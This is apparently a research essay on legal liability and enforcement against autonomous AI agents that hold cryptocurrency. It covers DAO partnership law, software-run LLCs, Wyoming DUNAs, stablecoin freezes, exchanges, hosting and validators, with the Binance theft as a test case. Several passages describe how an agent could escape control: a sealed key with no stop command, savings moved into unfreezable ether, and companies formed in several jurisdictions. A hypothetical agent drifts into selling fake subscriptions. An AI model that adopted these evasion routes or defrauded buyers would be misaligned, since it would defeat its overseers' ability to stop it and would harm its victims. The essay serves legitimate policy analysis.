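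Developers have done better in civil cases over fraud by strangers. In Risley v. Universal Navigation, people who had bought scam tokens on Uniswap sued the company that built it. Judge Failla dismissed the case in 2023, comparing it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because someone used the car to rob a bank. The appeals court agreed in February 2025 that the company hadn't sold the tokens. Donoho explains that American courts have distinguished exchanges that stand between buyer and seller from those whose operators only supply the code they trade with.

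These cases aren't fully consistent, but they suggest three questions about a developer: whether they kept running part of the service, whether they made money from its use, and whether they knew about particular crimes and carried on. A programmer who publishes code and leaves is in a much better position than one who also runs the website, collects the fees and knows about the thefts. The Dutch court is the exception, because it treated the decision to build something unstoppable as part of the offence.

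### What changes when the software is an AI agent

An AI agent can't be a partner, because partners have to be persons. It can't be an "agent" in the legal sense either. The *Restatement of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. If five people's AI agents hold a DAO's tokens and cast all the votes, a court would therefore look for the five people. It is much less clear whether they could become partners while knowing nothing about the business, since they might never have associated with one another.

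Courts have been unwilling to accept that software is responsible for its own actions. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer the wrong rules for a bereavement discount. When he brought a claim, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for what it did. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or couldn't have foreseen the harm.

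Claims that depend on what somebody knew are harder. Fraud normally requires a person who knew that a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If an agent generates a false statement that its operator never sees, there may be no such person. Singapore's highest court considered a simpler case in Quoine v. B2C2 (2020). A trading program had sold ether for about 250 times its market price because of a fault at an exchange, and the exchange reversed the trades. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer was thinking when he wrote the program. That approach makes sense for software that follows fixed rules, but it helps much less with a language model, whose developer had no particular sale in mind and whose operator may have given it only a general instruction to make money.

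Lawyers can often avoid having to prove anyone's state of mind by suing for breach of contract or, if the agent sold a token, for failure to register a security. Product liability is less promising because American courts are reluctant to let people recover purely financial losses in negligence or product cases. The victims in Sarcuni overcame that reluctance only by showing a special relationship with the protocol. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules treat software as a product, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses.

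The Tornado Cash questions apply fairly directly to people who build agents. Someone who publishes a free toolkit is in roughly the same position as Uniswap's developers. Someone who also hosts the agents, takes a share of what they earn and ignores complaints about fraud is closer to Storm's position. Conway Research, which sells Automatons their servers and access to language models, is somewhere in between. The agents depend on its business, but selling a server to a fraudster isn't normally a crime if the seller doesn't know about the fraud.

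### One fraud with three kinds of owner

Suppose an agent sells 500 people $200 subscriptions to a market-research service that doesn't exist. It collects $100,000 in USDC and spends $60,000 on advertising and computing before anyone complains, which leaves $40,000.

**Bob owns the agent.** He launched it, he has a copy of the key, and the profits go to him. If he told it to run the scam, or found out and let it continue, he has committed fraud and may go to prison. If he knew nothing, the buyers can still argue that he owes them a refund because he sold them something through his software and never delivered it. They might also argue that he was negligent to leave it unsupervised. A consumer protection agency could also act, often without having to prove that he meant to deceive anyone.

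A court can order Bob to hand over the $40,000 and jail him for contempt if he refuses. The buyers can seek the other $60,000 from his savings and part of his wages, but they can recover everything only if he has that much. The company that supplied the language model has far more money, but it made no promise to the buyers, and they would have to show that it was at fault.

**A DAO owns the agent.** Its token holders voted to launch the agent, and they share what it earns. The buyers can sue the DAO as an association, as the CFTC did in the Ooki case, and its members as partners. Under Burns's approach, the members include everyone who held a token at the time, while Samuels's theory includes only the holders with a real say. Alice, who has $20 of tokens and has never voted, is liable under Burns's approach but not under Samuels's.

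The buyers would probably concentrate on the richest member they could find, perhaps a Californian investment fund that holds 15 per cent of the tokens and has a record of voting. Even if the token holders release the agent's remaining $40,000, the fund could owe the whole $60,000 shortfall. If the partners share losses in proportion to their tokens, the fund's own share is only $9,000, and it would have to recover the other $51,000 from people it may know only by their blockchain addresses. The buyers may do better here than against Bob, because one wealthy partner is enough to cover the shortfall. But they may get nothing if every holder is anonymous, and they would have a much harder case against the members if the DAO had set up a company with limited liability.

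**The owner has abandoned the agent.** Bob launched the agent to sell a real newsletter. He sealed its key in protected hardware with no stop command, so that he couldn't take the money himself, and then lost interest. The agent kept paying for its own server, and eight months later it started selling the fake subscriptions.

Bob is still the obvious defendant, since losing interest in a dangerous thing doesn't end his responsibility for releasing it. The buyers' best claim is that he was negligent, because a careful person would have kept a way to stop the agent. The Dutch court's reasoning in Pertsev's case supports them, because Bob chose a design that left him unable to intervene. But Bob has better arguments than before. The buyers lost only money, he never dealt with them, he earned nothing from the scam, and nobody had warned him that a newsletter seller might turn to fraud. If a share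 of the sales had gone to his wallet the whole time, he would have trouble claiming that he had abandoned the agent.

The buyers first have to find him. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court found the forensic evidence linking Roman Sterlingov to Bitcoin Fog, an anonymous mixer, reliable enough to support his conviction. Investigators traced him partly through payments made for the site's domain name about ten years before his arrest. Somebody also paid for Bob's first server and put the first money in the agent's wallet, and records of those payments could lead the buyers to him.

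If nobody finds Bob, the government can still use civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the money itself that doesn't need a human defendant, and return what it recovers to the victims. But winning the lawsuit doesn't give the government control of the money. Circle could freeze the $40,000 while it remains in USDC. If the agent has changed it into ether, only the sealed program can send it anywhere, and a court can't enforce an order against a program by holding it in contempt.

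### Whether the law always leads to a person

Many lawyers think none of this is very new. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that because AI systems have no intentions, the law should judge the people and companies that build and use them by objective standards, such as reasonable care. On this view someone can always be held responsible, because every agent has a maker and someone who set it running. California's rule on the autonomy defence follows the same logic.

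Allen and colleagues doubt whom enforcement would reach when no human directs the transactions. That doubt has little force where Bob owns the agent, since the law doesn't require him to have directed each sale. It has more force once he has abandoned the agent. A court could still name him as the person responsible, but it might not find that he was negligent, and it might be unable to locate him.

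The usual problem may be too many possible defendants rather than too few. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The customer authorised the spending, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the customer who gave vague instructions, the company whose model misread them, the seller whose own agent drove a hard bargain, the platform that ranked the options or the firm that processed the payment. Wagman writes that there is currently no rule for choosing among them, and suggests asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

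That test also gives a sensible result for an abandoned agent. Bob could have prevented the fraud with little effort by writing a stop command into the program before he sealed it. Lawmakers could go further and make anyone who releases an agent without a stop command liable for whatever it does, with no need to prove negligence. That would remove most of Bob's defences and give others a good reason to keep a stop command. Such a rule is harder to justify if the agent has copied itself and rewritten its code several times, and a distant copy that Bob never knew existed commits the fraud. The rule also wouldn't help the buyers recover their money if Bob has none.

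## Legal entities run by software

Registering a company is the usual way to avoid a partner's unlimited liability. If the token holders behind the fake subscriptions had put their agent into a limited liability company (LLC), the Californian fund would normally have lost only its stake in the business and Alice only her $20, unless either of them had taken part in the fraud.

A company can also own things that a wallet can't hold. Suppose Bob's agent has earned $400,000 in stablecoins and needs a building for its servers. A land registry has to record an owner, and software can't be one. If Bob buys the building in his own name, his creditors can take it and his heirs can inherit it. An LLC can own the building, sign the electricity contract, open a bank account and sue a supplier who doesn't deliver. Ayrey's plan to move Truth Terminal's money into a foundation served a similar purpose.

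In return, the company becomes easy to find. It usually pays the state a yearly fee and names somebody at a street address to accept lawsuits. It also has tax duties, and to get a federal tax number it must name a "responsible party", whom the Internal Revenue Service requires to be a human being. Since 2018, American banks have also had to identify an individual who controls a company before opening an account for it. If the company disobeys a court, the judge can usually order the people who run it to comply and jail them if they refuse.

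### Bayern's company without members

The owners of an LLC are its members, and a contract called the operating agreement sets out how the company makes decisions. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that some American states allow a company to carry on with no members at all while software runs it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the method in four steps:

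1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does what the software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software's hardware, and any intellectual property rights in it, to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and nobody replaces them.

Everyone accepts steps 1 and 3. Step 2 relies on the broad freedom LLC law gives people to write their own agreements. A company can already pay its owners by a formula that a program calculates, and a court will enforce the result even if no human followed the calculation. Bayern extends this reasoning from a single payment to every decision the company makes.

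Step 4 is the controversial one. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) argues that an operating agreement can change this rule, because the statute lists the rules an agreement can't override and the 90-day rule isn't among them. The paper also cites New York's law, which sets the period at 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides.

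If one state allows companies with no members, such a company could register there and do business in the others, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is registered to questions about its internal management.

Regulators could still act against such a company, people could sue it, and the state could dissolve it. Bayern doesn't claim otherwise. The software would at least have to hire a lawyer when the company needed one, or the company would lose by default, as Ooki DAO did. The founder could arrange for a lawyer in advance.

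### Scherer's objection

Scherer (2018) argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that the statutes don't allow an LLC without members. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading a company with no members stops being an LLC. He also thinks the statutes' many references to members and managers imply that such people exist, and that courts would reject a company run by nobody as absurd.

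Bayern replies that a definition can't override a specific rule elsewhere in the same statute, and New York's statute has such a rule, which lets a company continue for a time after it loses its last member. Virginia lets a company start without members and sets no default deadline for finding one. Lawyers use these "shelf" companies to have an entity ready before a client needs it. Dissolution wouldn't end the company at once, because it continues to exist while somebody settles its affairs, which can take years.

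Bayern argues convincingly that a company can exist without members for a while, but less convincingly that it can do so forever. A shelf company has no members only until it gets its first owner. New York's 180-day period gives the last member's legal representative time to continue the company and bring in a new member. A judge could accept all of Bayern's points about definitions and still refuse to enforce an agreement that extends the period indefinitely, because nobody would be looking for a new member.

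However, the idea doesn't depend on step 4. Bayern describes two LLCs in which each is the other's only member, so neither has a human member. He also imagines a company with 1,000 scattered members, of whom 990 must agree before anything can change. If the founder pays 20 of them to promise to vote no, at most 980 can ever agree, so the company has members but they can't interfere with the software.

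Neither man could cite a court decision on a company like this. Bayern expects the question of whether a company can lack members to reach a court late, if at all. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and object. It's hard to say what wrong they have suffered or who should get the house. But if the software had defrauded someone, the victim would have an ordinary claim against the company, and the court could order the house sold to pay the victim without deciding that question.

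### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) agrees with Bayern that software can control a company, though not with all of his reasoning. LoPucki considers such control a threat to humanity. For example, a program that locks people's files and demands a ransom can collect bitcoin without a company, but it can't lease an office, open a bank account or sue anyone. Using a fake human identity would be illegal and always risk discovery. A company gives the program a lawful identity that business people are used to dealing with.

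Bayern had played down the danger, arguing that any willing human can already let software run their company. LoPucki answers that most human partners would refuse to do some things, and that fear of prison or of what their friends think restrains them further. Humans are also hard to copy, whereas a new company can cost as little as $70 and take an hour to form. If a program had a company in each of ten jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction had a 90 per cent chance of banning software-run companies, on average one company would survive. If the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one surviving would be about 65 per cent.

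Courts can seize the building and bank balance of a company run by software, even though the threat of prison can't deter the software. LoPucki argues that such companies are dangerous because they give software access to the ordinary economy, but ordinary assets are the ones a court can most easily take.

The two also disagree about the founder's incentives. LoPucki expects some people to create such companies to avoid liability, by setting the software a general goal and then giving up control, which would make criminal intent hard to prove. Bayern points out that an LLC doesn't protect people from liability for their own wrongs, so a selfish developer may have little reason to set one up. LoPucki's argument is more persuasive for crimes that require intent, and Bayern's for negligence.

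LoPucki doubts that governments can stop software from controlling companies, because they compete to sell registrations. Fees and taxes from companies made up 27 per cent of Delaware's budget in 2004. If one state banned control by software, founders would register elsewhere. To test Delaware's checks, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document provides for management by an LLC instead of a board. Delaware registered it and later accepted an annual report that named no director.

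*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* takes the opposite view of corporations, arguing that their managers must be human, although a legal entity may manage other kinds of firm. LoPucki's experiment shows what a registry will accept for filing, but it doesn't settle the question, because a judge may not uphold the filing and a human professor had set up the company.

Anonymity makes enforcement even harder. LoPucki cites a study in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients. Twenty-two per cent of the firms required no identity documents. One of the researchers had earlier formed a Nevada corporation and opened an account for it at a large American bank using a scan of a driving licence with an old address. That was before the 2018 rule on identifying a company's controllers.

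LoPucki thought a bill that would make American companies disclose their owners had little chance of passing, but Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021. Companies began reporting to FinCEN in 2024. In March 2025, however, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, which left them with much the same federal secrecy as before.

### Wyoming's entities for DAOs

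Reyes (2021) describes several states as considering changes to their statutes to accommodate businesses run entirely by code. Wyoming's 2021 law let a DAO become an LLC by stating in its registration papers that it was a DAO. Founders could choose an "algorithmically managed" company, run by smart contracts, but only if someone could update the contracts. This excluded code that nobody can change, such as Tornado Cash's. In 2022 the legislature amended the law so that members either manage the company themselves or share that role with the contracts.

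CityDAO used this form to buy 40 acres of land near Cody, Wyoming. American CryptoFed DAO, the first DAO to register in Wyoming, applied to the SEC to register its tokens. In November 2022 the SEC began proceedings to stop the token registration, alleging that the application was misleading. The DAO's Wyoming registration had given it a legal identity but did not exempt it from securities law.

An LLC suits a small group better than thousands of strangers trading tokens. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) created another form for these larger groups, known as a DUNA. A DUNA needs at least 100 members and a common nonprofit purpose. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and its members aren't liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. Unless the DAO's own rules differ, anyone who buys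 a voting token becomes a member. In the Sarcuni case, by contrast, holding a token was enough to make someone a possible partner with unlimited liability.

A DUNA may earn profits but must spend them on its purpose or save them for it. It can't pay dividends, but some of the value may still reach members, because it can pay them reasonable compensation for services, including voting, and buy back their membership interests. The Wyoming Legislature (2026) passed amendments that keep both the ban on dividends and the 100-member minimum. If membership falls below 100, the DUNA normally becomes an ordinary nonprofit association.

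An agent trying to build up resources would reinvest its profits anyway, so the ban on dividends would not be an obstacle. The DUNA's members are a bigger obstacle because, unless its rules provide otherwise, they can vote to replace its administrators, sell its property or close it down.

A DUNA can pay a $5 filing fee to name an agent to receive lawsuits. If it doesn't, a plaintiff can serve one of its administrators or, failing that, any member. A judgment against the DUNA isn't a judgment against the member who received the papers.

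The P2P Foundation's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* reproduces an argument by Miles Jennings and David Kerr that treating DAOs as partnerships would be "catastrophic" for their members, and that a DUNA solves the problem. Both have an interest in the matter. Jennings is a lawyer for the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, which is a defendant in the Lido case, and Kerr's firm helps DAOs set up DUNAs. But they are right about the DUNA's main benefit, at least for members who have done nothing wrong themselves.

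Nouns, a DAO that funds creative projects, was an early user of this legal form. Uniswap's token holders followed in September 2025 and named their association DUNI. The proposal set aside about $16.5 million in UNI for legal defence and taxes, including any taxes owed for earlier years. DUNI could then sign the services contract, part of the UNIfication vote, with Uniswap's development company.

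AI agents can already vote with governance tokens, and the forum post *legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* considers what happens when they cast most of the votes. In a DUNA, the agent's owner would be the member, because the statute admits only people and legal entities. But an LLC is a legal entity, so somebody could form 100 LLCs in Wyoming for $10,000 ($100 each), let software run them and enrol them as members. A court might well refuse to treat them as 100 separate members who had joined by mutual consent.

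### Laws on AI-run companies

Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines the rationale for these laws. They don't clearly stop Bayern's method, in which the company is already a legal person and the software only makes its decisions, so no state has to recognise the software as a person.

Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, went much further, barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. That would stop anyone from openly appointing an AI as manager, but a founder might still argue that the software holds no office and that the company is merely following its operating agreement. A founder could also register in another state, as LoPucki predicted.

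Other proposals would give AI a recognised role. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* would let AI manage private, non-corporate firms under certain conditions, but would keep it off corporate boards because corporations can do more damage. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that the school's clinic has explored whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO or hold its own membership interest.

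### What a court can reach

Suppose Bob's agent now has its LLC, which owns the $400,000 building and has $50,000 in a bank. A customer wins a $100,000 judgment against the LLC. The customer can collect the $50,000 from the bank and force a sale of the building to cover the rest. Neither step requires the software to do anything. If the company had been sending other people's money without a licence, regulators would also have a name and an address to start from.

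If the agent had kept everything in ether, with the key sealed in hardware, the customer might collect nothing on the same judgment. But the agent would not have the building either. It could try to keep both advantages by holding most of its wealth in the sealed wallet and giving the company only what it needs each month. The customer could then argue that the wallet also belongs to the company, and a court might agree. Collecting the ether would still require the key or a person with the power to make the program pay.

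## Where authorities can still intervene: stablecoins, exchanges, websites and hosting

If the sealed agent had kept its savings in USDC, the customer wouldn't have needed the key, because a court could have turned to Circle instead. Other companies also have power over an agent. Exchanges control its access to ordinary money. Shops and banks can refuse to deal with it, and a hosting company can switch it off. The best recent evidence of what these powers achieve comes from a theft by humans on 29 October 2026, when hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (ABC News, 2026) calls it the biggest crypto heist in history.

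### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

The contract behind a large stablecoin keeps a blacklist of addresses, which only the issuer can change. Once Tether blacklists an address, the contract for its stablecoin, USDT, rejects every transfer from that address. The holder still has the private key but cannot use it to move the USDT. Circle's contract for USDC also rejects transfers to a blacklisted address. Other tokens at a blacklisted address are unaffected.

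Most freezes are routine. EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026) describes one from 9 November, when Tether blacklisted all five addresses in the same Ethereum block. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue the same number to a victim or a government. According to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses holding more than $2.24 billion over twelve months, and has only ever removed 3.6 per cent of blacklisted addresses from the list.

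FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026) put Tether's total freezes at $4.4 billion in April. Tether froze about $1.57 billion more after the Binance theft, according to Daodu's *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (2026), so the total is now at least about $6 billion. Circle has historically frozen much less. AMLBot, a company that sells compliance tools, counted $109 million frozen by Circle between 2023 and 2025, against $3.3 billion by Tether. After the Binance theft, Circle froze more than $800 million of the stolen money in a day.

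Tether acted on the stolen USDT on Ethereum 37 minutes after it arrived, and Circle blocked the USDC before the thieves could swap any of it, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). But a freeze can come too late. Tether's process needs several signatures, and the first one appears on the public ledger, so the holder can see it before the freeze takes effect. AMLBot reported in 2025 that one such gap lasted 44 minutes, and that holders had moved about $78 million out of USDT addresses during these gaps since 2017. That sum is small compared with what Tether froze. The study covers only this final step, however, because the ledger doesn't record when the police first contacted Tether. That earlier wait may be much longer in a case less famous than Binance's.

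### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2025, takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest. It requires licensed stablecoin issuers to hold safe assets worth at least as much as their tokens, and to be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens when a lawful order requires it. The order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency and identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision. The issuer or holder must be able to seek a review.

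Tether is based in El Salvador, but the Act reaches foreign issuers through the exchanges. An American exchange may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin unless that company can and will obey such orders. An issuer willing to give up American exchanges could ignore the rule, but its token would be harder to sell.

The Act also requires licensed issuers to identify their customers, but an issuer's direct customers are mostly exchanges and trading firms. Somebody who receives USDC from a stranger doesn't need an account with Circle, and the Act doesn't restrict direct transfers between two individuals or people's use of their own wallets. An agent could therefore hold millions of dollars in USDC without Circle knowing who runs it. Circle could freeze the money, but it would need a legal reason. Freeze orders usually rest on a suspected crime, a sanction or a debt, and none of these applies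 to an agent that has only earned a lot of money.

### Money without an issuer

Bitcoin and ether have no company behind them that could keep a blacklist. Each network's rules let anyone with a valid signature move the coins, and those rules change only if the people who run the network adopt new software. Some stablecoins have no blacklist either. One is LUSD, which users create by locking up ether in contracts that nobody can alter. Another is DAI, a much larger token, although some of its backing has been in USDC, which Circle can freeze.

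The thieves understood this, and the FBI observed them converting what they could, mainly into ether (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). By 7 November they had also turned about $175 million into roughly 2,300 bitcoin (EconoTimes, 2026, *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)*).

Moving from stablecoins into ether avoids the risk that an issuer will freeze the funds, but it exposes the holder to changes in ether's price. Ether was worth about $2,217 just after the theft, according to Daodu, and about $1,760 three weeks later, based on the amounts Radar Digital reports. Anyone who had moved $1 million from stablecoins into ether at the start would have had about $795,000 left. A loss like that could bankrupt an agent with monthly bills in dollars, even if no one froze its funds.

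Agents mostly use stablecoins, particularly USDC, and the main reason is their predictable prices, according to *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the University of Cambridge. But an agent could keep only its spending money in stablecoins, which would expose only a small part of its wealth to a freeze. Wu describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gave 36 language models a choice of money in 9,000 scenarios. The models chose stablecoins for 53 per cent of payments but bitcoin for 79 per cent of long-term savings. These choices were hypothetical, so they are weak evidence of what an agent would do with a real balance.

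### Exchanges and seized keys

An exchange that follows the rules asks for identity documents before it lets a customer withdraw dollars. It also screens incoming payments for links to known crimes and passes the names of sender and recipient to the next exchange, under an international standard called the travel rule. Investigators can use a subpoena to learn who owns an account. They can also have the exchange hold the money if they get a court order, and often an urgent request is enough.

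These checks are more powerful because the ledger is public and permanent. If Bob's agent pays a supplier who later cashes out, investigators can trace the money from the supplier's account back to the agent's address, and then to whoever first funded it. The trail can still be useful ten years later, as it was in the Bitcoin Fog case.

However, these checks work only if the exchange applies them properly. Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking American anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Marino and Juels add that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them, which suggests that the controls miss a good deal of laundering.

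Authorities sometimes seize coins by obtaining the private key that controls them. In 2022, American investigators used a warrant to search a suspect's cloud storage account, decrypted a file of private keys and seized about 94,000 of the roughly 120,000 bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. Bob's agent would be vulnerable to the same method if its key were stored in a file on a rented server. The police could serve a warrant on the hosting company, copy the disk and send the ether to a government wallet without cooperation from Bob or the agent.

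A much larger seizure became public in October 2025, when prosecutors in Brooklyn asked a court to forfeit 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. They accused the owner, Chen Zhi, of running scam compounds in Cambodia that used forced labour. He had kept the keys himself, but the US government already had the coins when it filed the case and didn't explain how it got them. Blockchain researchers had earlier found that the keys to many of the addresses that held the coins came from a faulty random number generator, which made them possible to guess. When owners hold their own keys, no bank can be ordered to hand over the money, but anyone who finds a weakness in how a key was made or stored can take it, including a government.

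### Websites, shops and banks

A court can order a website's host or domain registrar to take the site offline, as a judge did with Ooki DAO's website. The companies behind several DeFi sites also screen visitors' wallets without a court order and block those linked to sanctions or theft.

Blocking access to a front end affects people much more than agents, which can easily write the code to call a smart contract directly. Closing the front end would cut off an agent's human customers but would not stop the agent's own trading.

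Refusals by shops and banks are harder to avoid. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, about two weeks after its launch on 8 September 2026. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself as an AI while browsing. Meta replied that users approve every purchase, but that check happens inside Muse, where Amazon can't see it. JPMorgan has barred outside agents from its customers' accounts, citing doubts about identity and liability. Amazon and JPMorgan both acted under their own terms, without waiting for a law or court ruling. They also have commercial motives. Amazon, for example, wants shoppers to see its own recommendations.

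Proof, an identity company in Boston, has designed a standard called x401 that could let agents back onto websites that have shut them out. A website can demand evidence that the agent acts for a particular person and that this person approved the transaction with a biometric signature. Proof checks the person's identity against a government document. This works for agents whose owners are willing to be identified. An agent with a hidden owner, or no owner, would fail the check, but would lose access only to businesses that require it.

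### Hosting companies and model providers

A freeze leaves an agent running without some of its money. Hosting companies can stop the agent itself, but its money stays where it is. They usually need no court order because their terms let them close accounts for abuse.

Governments can also intervene through hosting. In November, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it had seized cloud infrastructure behind FaceStealer, a North Korean scheme that tricked people who work in crypto (*Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt North Korea's Massive Theft of Cryptocurrency*, 2026). According to the FBI, the scheme had taken more than $400 million in 18 months, so the seizure came after most of the harm.

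An outage in October 2025 showed how much of the crypto industry relies on a few hosts. According to Wu, a failure at Amazon's cloud service took down Coinbase, Robinhood and several other platforms within minutes, while the Bitcoin and Ethereum networks kept running. An agent that kept its key with one of those companies might have been unable to pay anyone during the outage, even though its coins were safe.

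Model providers can act quickly once they notice a problem. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and over about ten days it banned the group's accounts as it identified them. Noticing the problem is harder, especially if the agent does nothing that looks like an attack. A newsletter business run by an agent with no owner would generate much the same requests as one run by a person. A provider might not ask who ultimately benefits from an account, and an agent built on a downloadable model has no provider to check who is behind it.

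In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The rule would not cover hosts in other countries, but it would do more to limit an agent's growth than a new licence for crypto services, because it would apply when the agent buys computing power.

### Whether validators can refuse a payment

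Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI asked not only exchanges but also node operators, who run the computers that store the ledger and relay transactions, to block a list of addresses after the theft. According to Greig, several platforms replied that they were decentralised and couldn't stop anyone from making transactions.

After the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, many of the companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks began to leave out Tornado Cash transactions. Wahrstätter and colleagues (2023), in *Blockchain Censorship*, found that companies doing this made 46 per cent of the blocks they studied. The average wait for an affected transaction rose by 85 per cent, from about 16 seconds to about 29.

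The effect was small because a transaction needs only one willing block producer. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. If a share c of the blocks excludes a payment, and the others accept it, the average wait is about

12 ÷ (1 − c) seconds.

At a refusal rate of 46 per cent the wait is 22 seconds, at 90 per cent it is two minutes and at 99 per cent it is 20 minutes. Even near-total refusal would therefore barely hinder an agent that pays its hosting bill monthly.

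To stop the payment completely, validators holding a majority of the staked ether would have to reject any block that contained it, whoever made the block. That would amount to an attack on the network's rules and could split Ethereum in two. No Ethereum validators did this over Tornado Cash.

Smaller networks are easier to control. After the Binance theft, Arbitrum's Security Council used its emergency powers again and froze 8,425 ether, worth about $19 million, along with 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens. An agent that moves to a network with lower fees may therefore be giving a dozen people the power to take its ether.

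### North Korea as a test

North Korea's hackers are probably the most heavily sanctioned users of crypto, so how much they manage to keep is some indication of how far these powers reach. In February 2025 they stole about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that investigators could still trace 69 per cent of the money and had lost track of 28 per cent. Exchanges, issuers and others had frozen less than 4 per cent, a far less successful response than the one to the Binance theft.

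| | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen | about $1.4 billion | about $6.4 billion |
| Main assets | ether and tokens representing staked ether | stablecoins, bitcoin, XRP and many others |
| Share frozen | 3.8%, after two months | 44%, after three weeks |

Most of the difference probably comes from what the thieves took. Bybit lost almost nothing that an issuer could freeze. Whale Alert's *Attacker linked to October Binance hack moves $35.52 million in ETH* (2026) lists $2.6 billion of the Binance money as frozen stablecoins on 26 November and about $1.9 billion as bitcoin and ether that were not frozen. Faster cooperation also helped, but only with coins that have an issuer.

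The legal process was slower than the freezes. By 12 November the Justice Department had a court's permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the $2.7 billion that several platforms had frozen, according to *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). On 23 November it filed to forfeit more than $1.1 billion, the step that can transfer ownership. *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) put the total frozen, seized or returned by then at over $2.9 billion. Yet little had gone back to Binance. *Binance hack recovery* (The Korea Daily, 2026) describes $28 million, less than half of one per cent of the loss, as the first major recovery, which arrived about five weeks after the theft.

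Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi on 18 November. It can deliver the order by sending messages to about 26,000 blockchain addresses. These messages give notice, as the CFTC's post in Ooki's forum did. They can't move any ether, but they may lead exchanges to hold the money if it reaches them.

On 20 November, the blockchain-tracing company Elliptic found that $2.35 billion was still in addresses linked to the theft, and saw few signs that anyone had turned the proceeds into usable cash, Radar Digital reports. The 18,270 bitcoin taken directly from Binance had not moved. The thieves may be waiting. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that this group usually hands stolen money to Chinese launderers straight away for a lump sum or a percentage. If it did so this time, North Korea has already received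 its share of whatever the launderers took on, and the launderers bear the loss when an issuer freezes any of the money.

The thefts keep growing. Chainalysis, another tracing company, attributed $660.5 million in thefts to North Korea for 2023 and $1.34 billion for 2024, according to The Record. Chainalysis put the 2025 figure at about $2 billion. Three thefts in 2026, from Binance, Bitget and KelpDAO, total about $7 billion before any recoveries. The business remains profitable despite years of sanctions, tracing and freezes.

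### How far an AI agent resembles North Korea

The comparison is sound for holding and moving money, since neither North Korea nor an agent needs a bank and software can automate most of the process. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets in the first days, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Its co-founder Tom Robinson thought this was ordinary automation supervised by people, not an AI agent. An agent could presumably do the same, but it wouldn't be much of an improvement on existing scripts.

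The comparison between an agent and North Korea's hackers fails when the agent has to spend its money. North Korea has territory, diplomats and launderers abroad, and no foreign police force can arrest its hackers at home. It can wait ten years to spend a coin. An agent runs on other people's computers, in countries with courts, and must pay those people every month. If the FBI published an agent's addresses as it published the hackers', the agent would have no comparable refuge.

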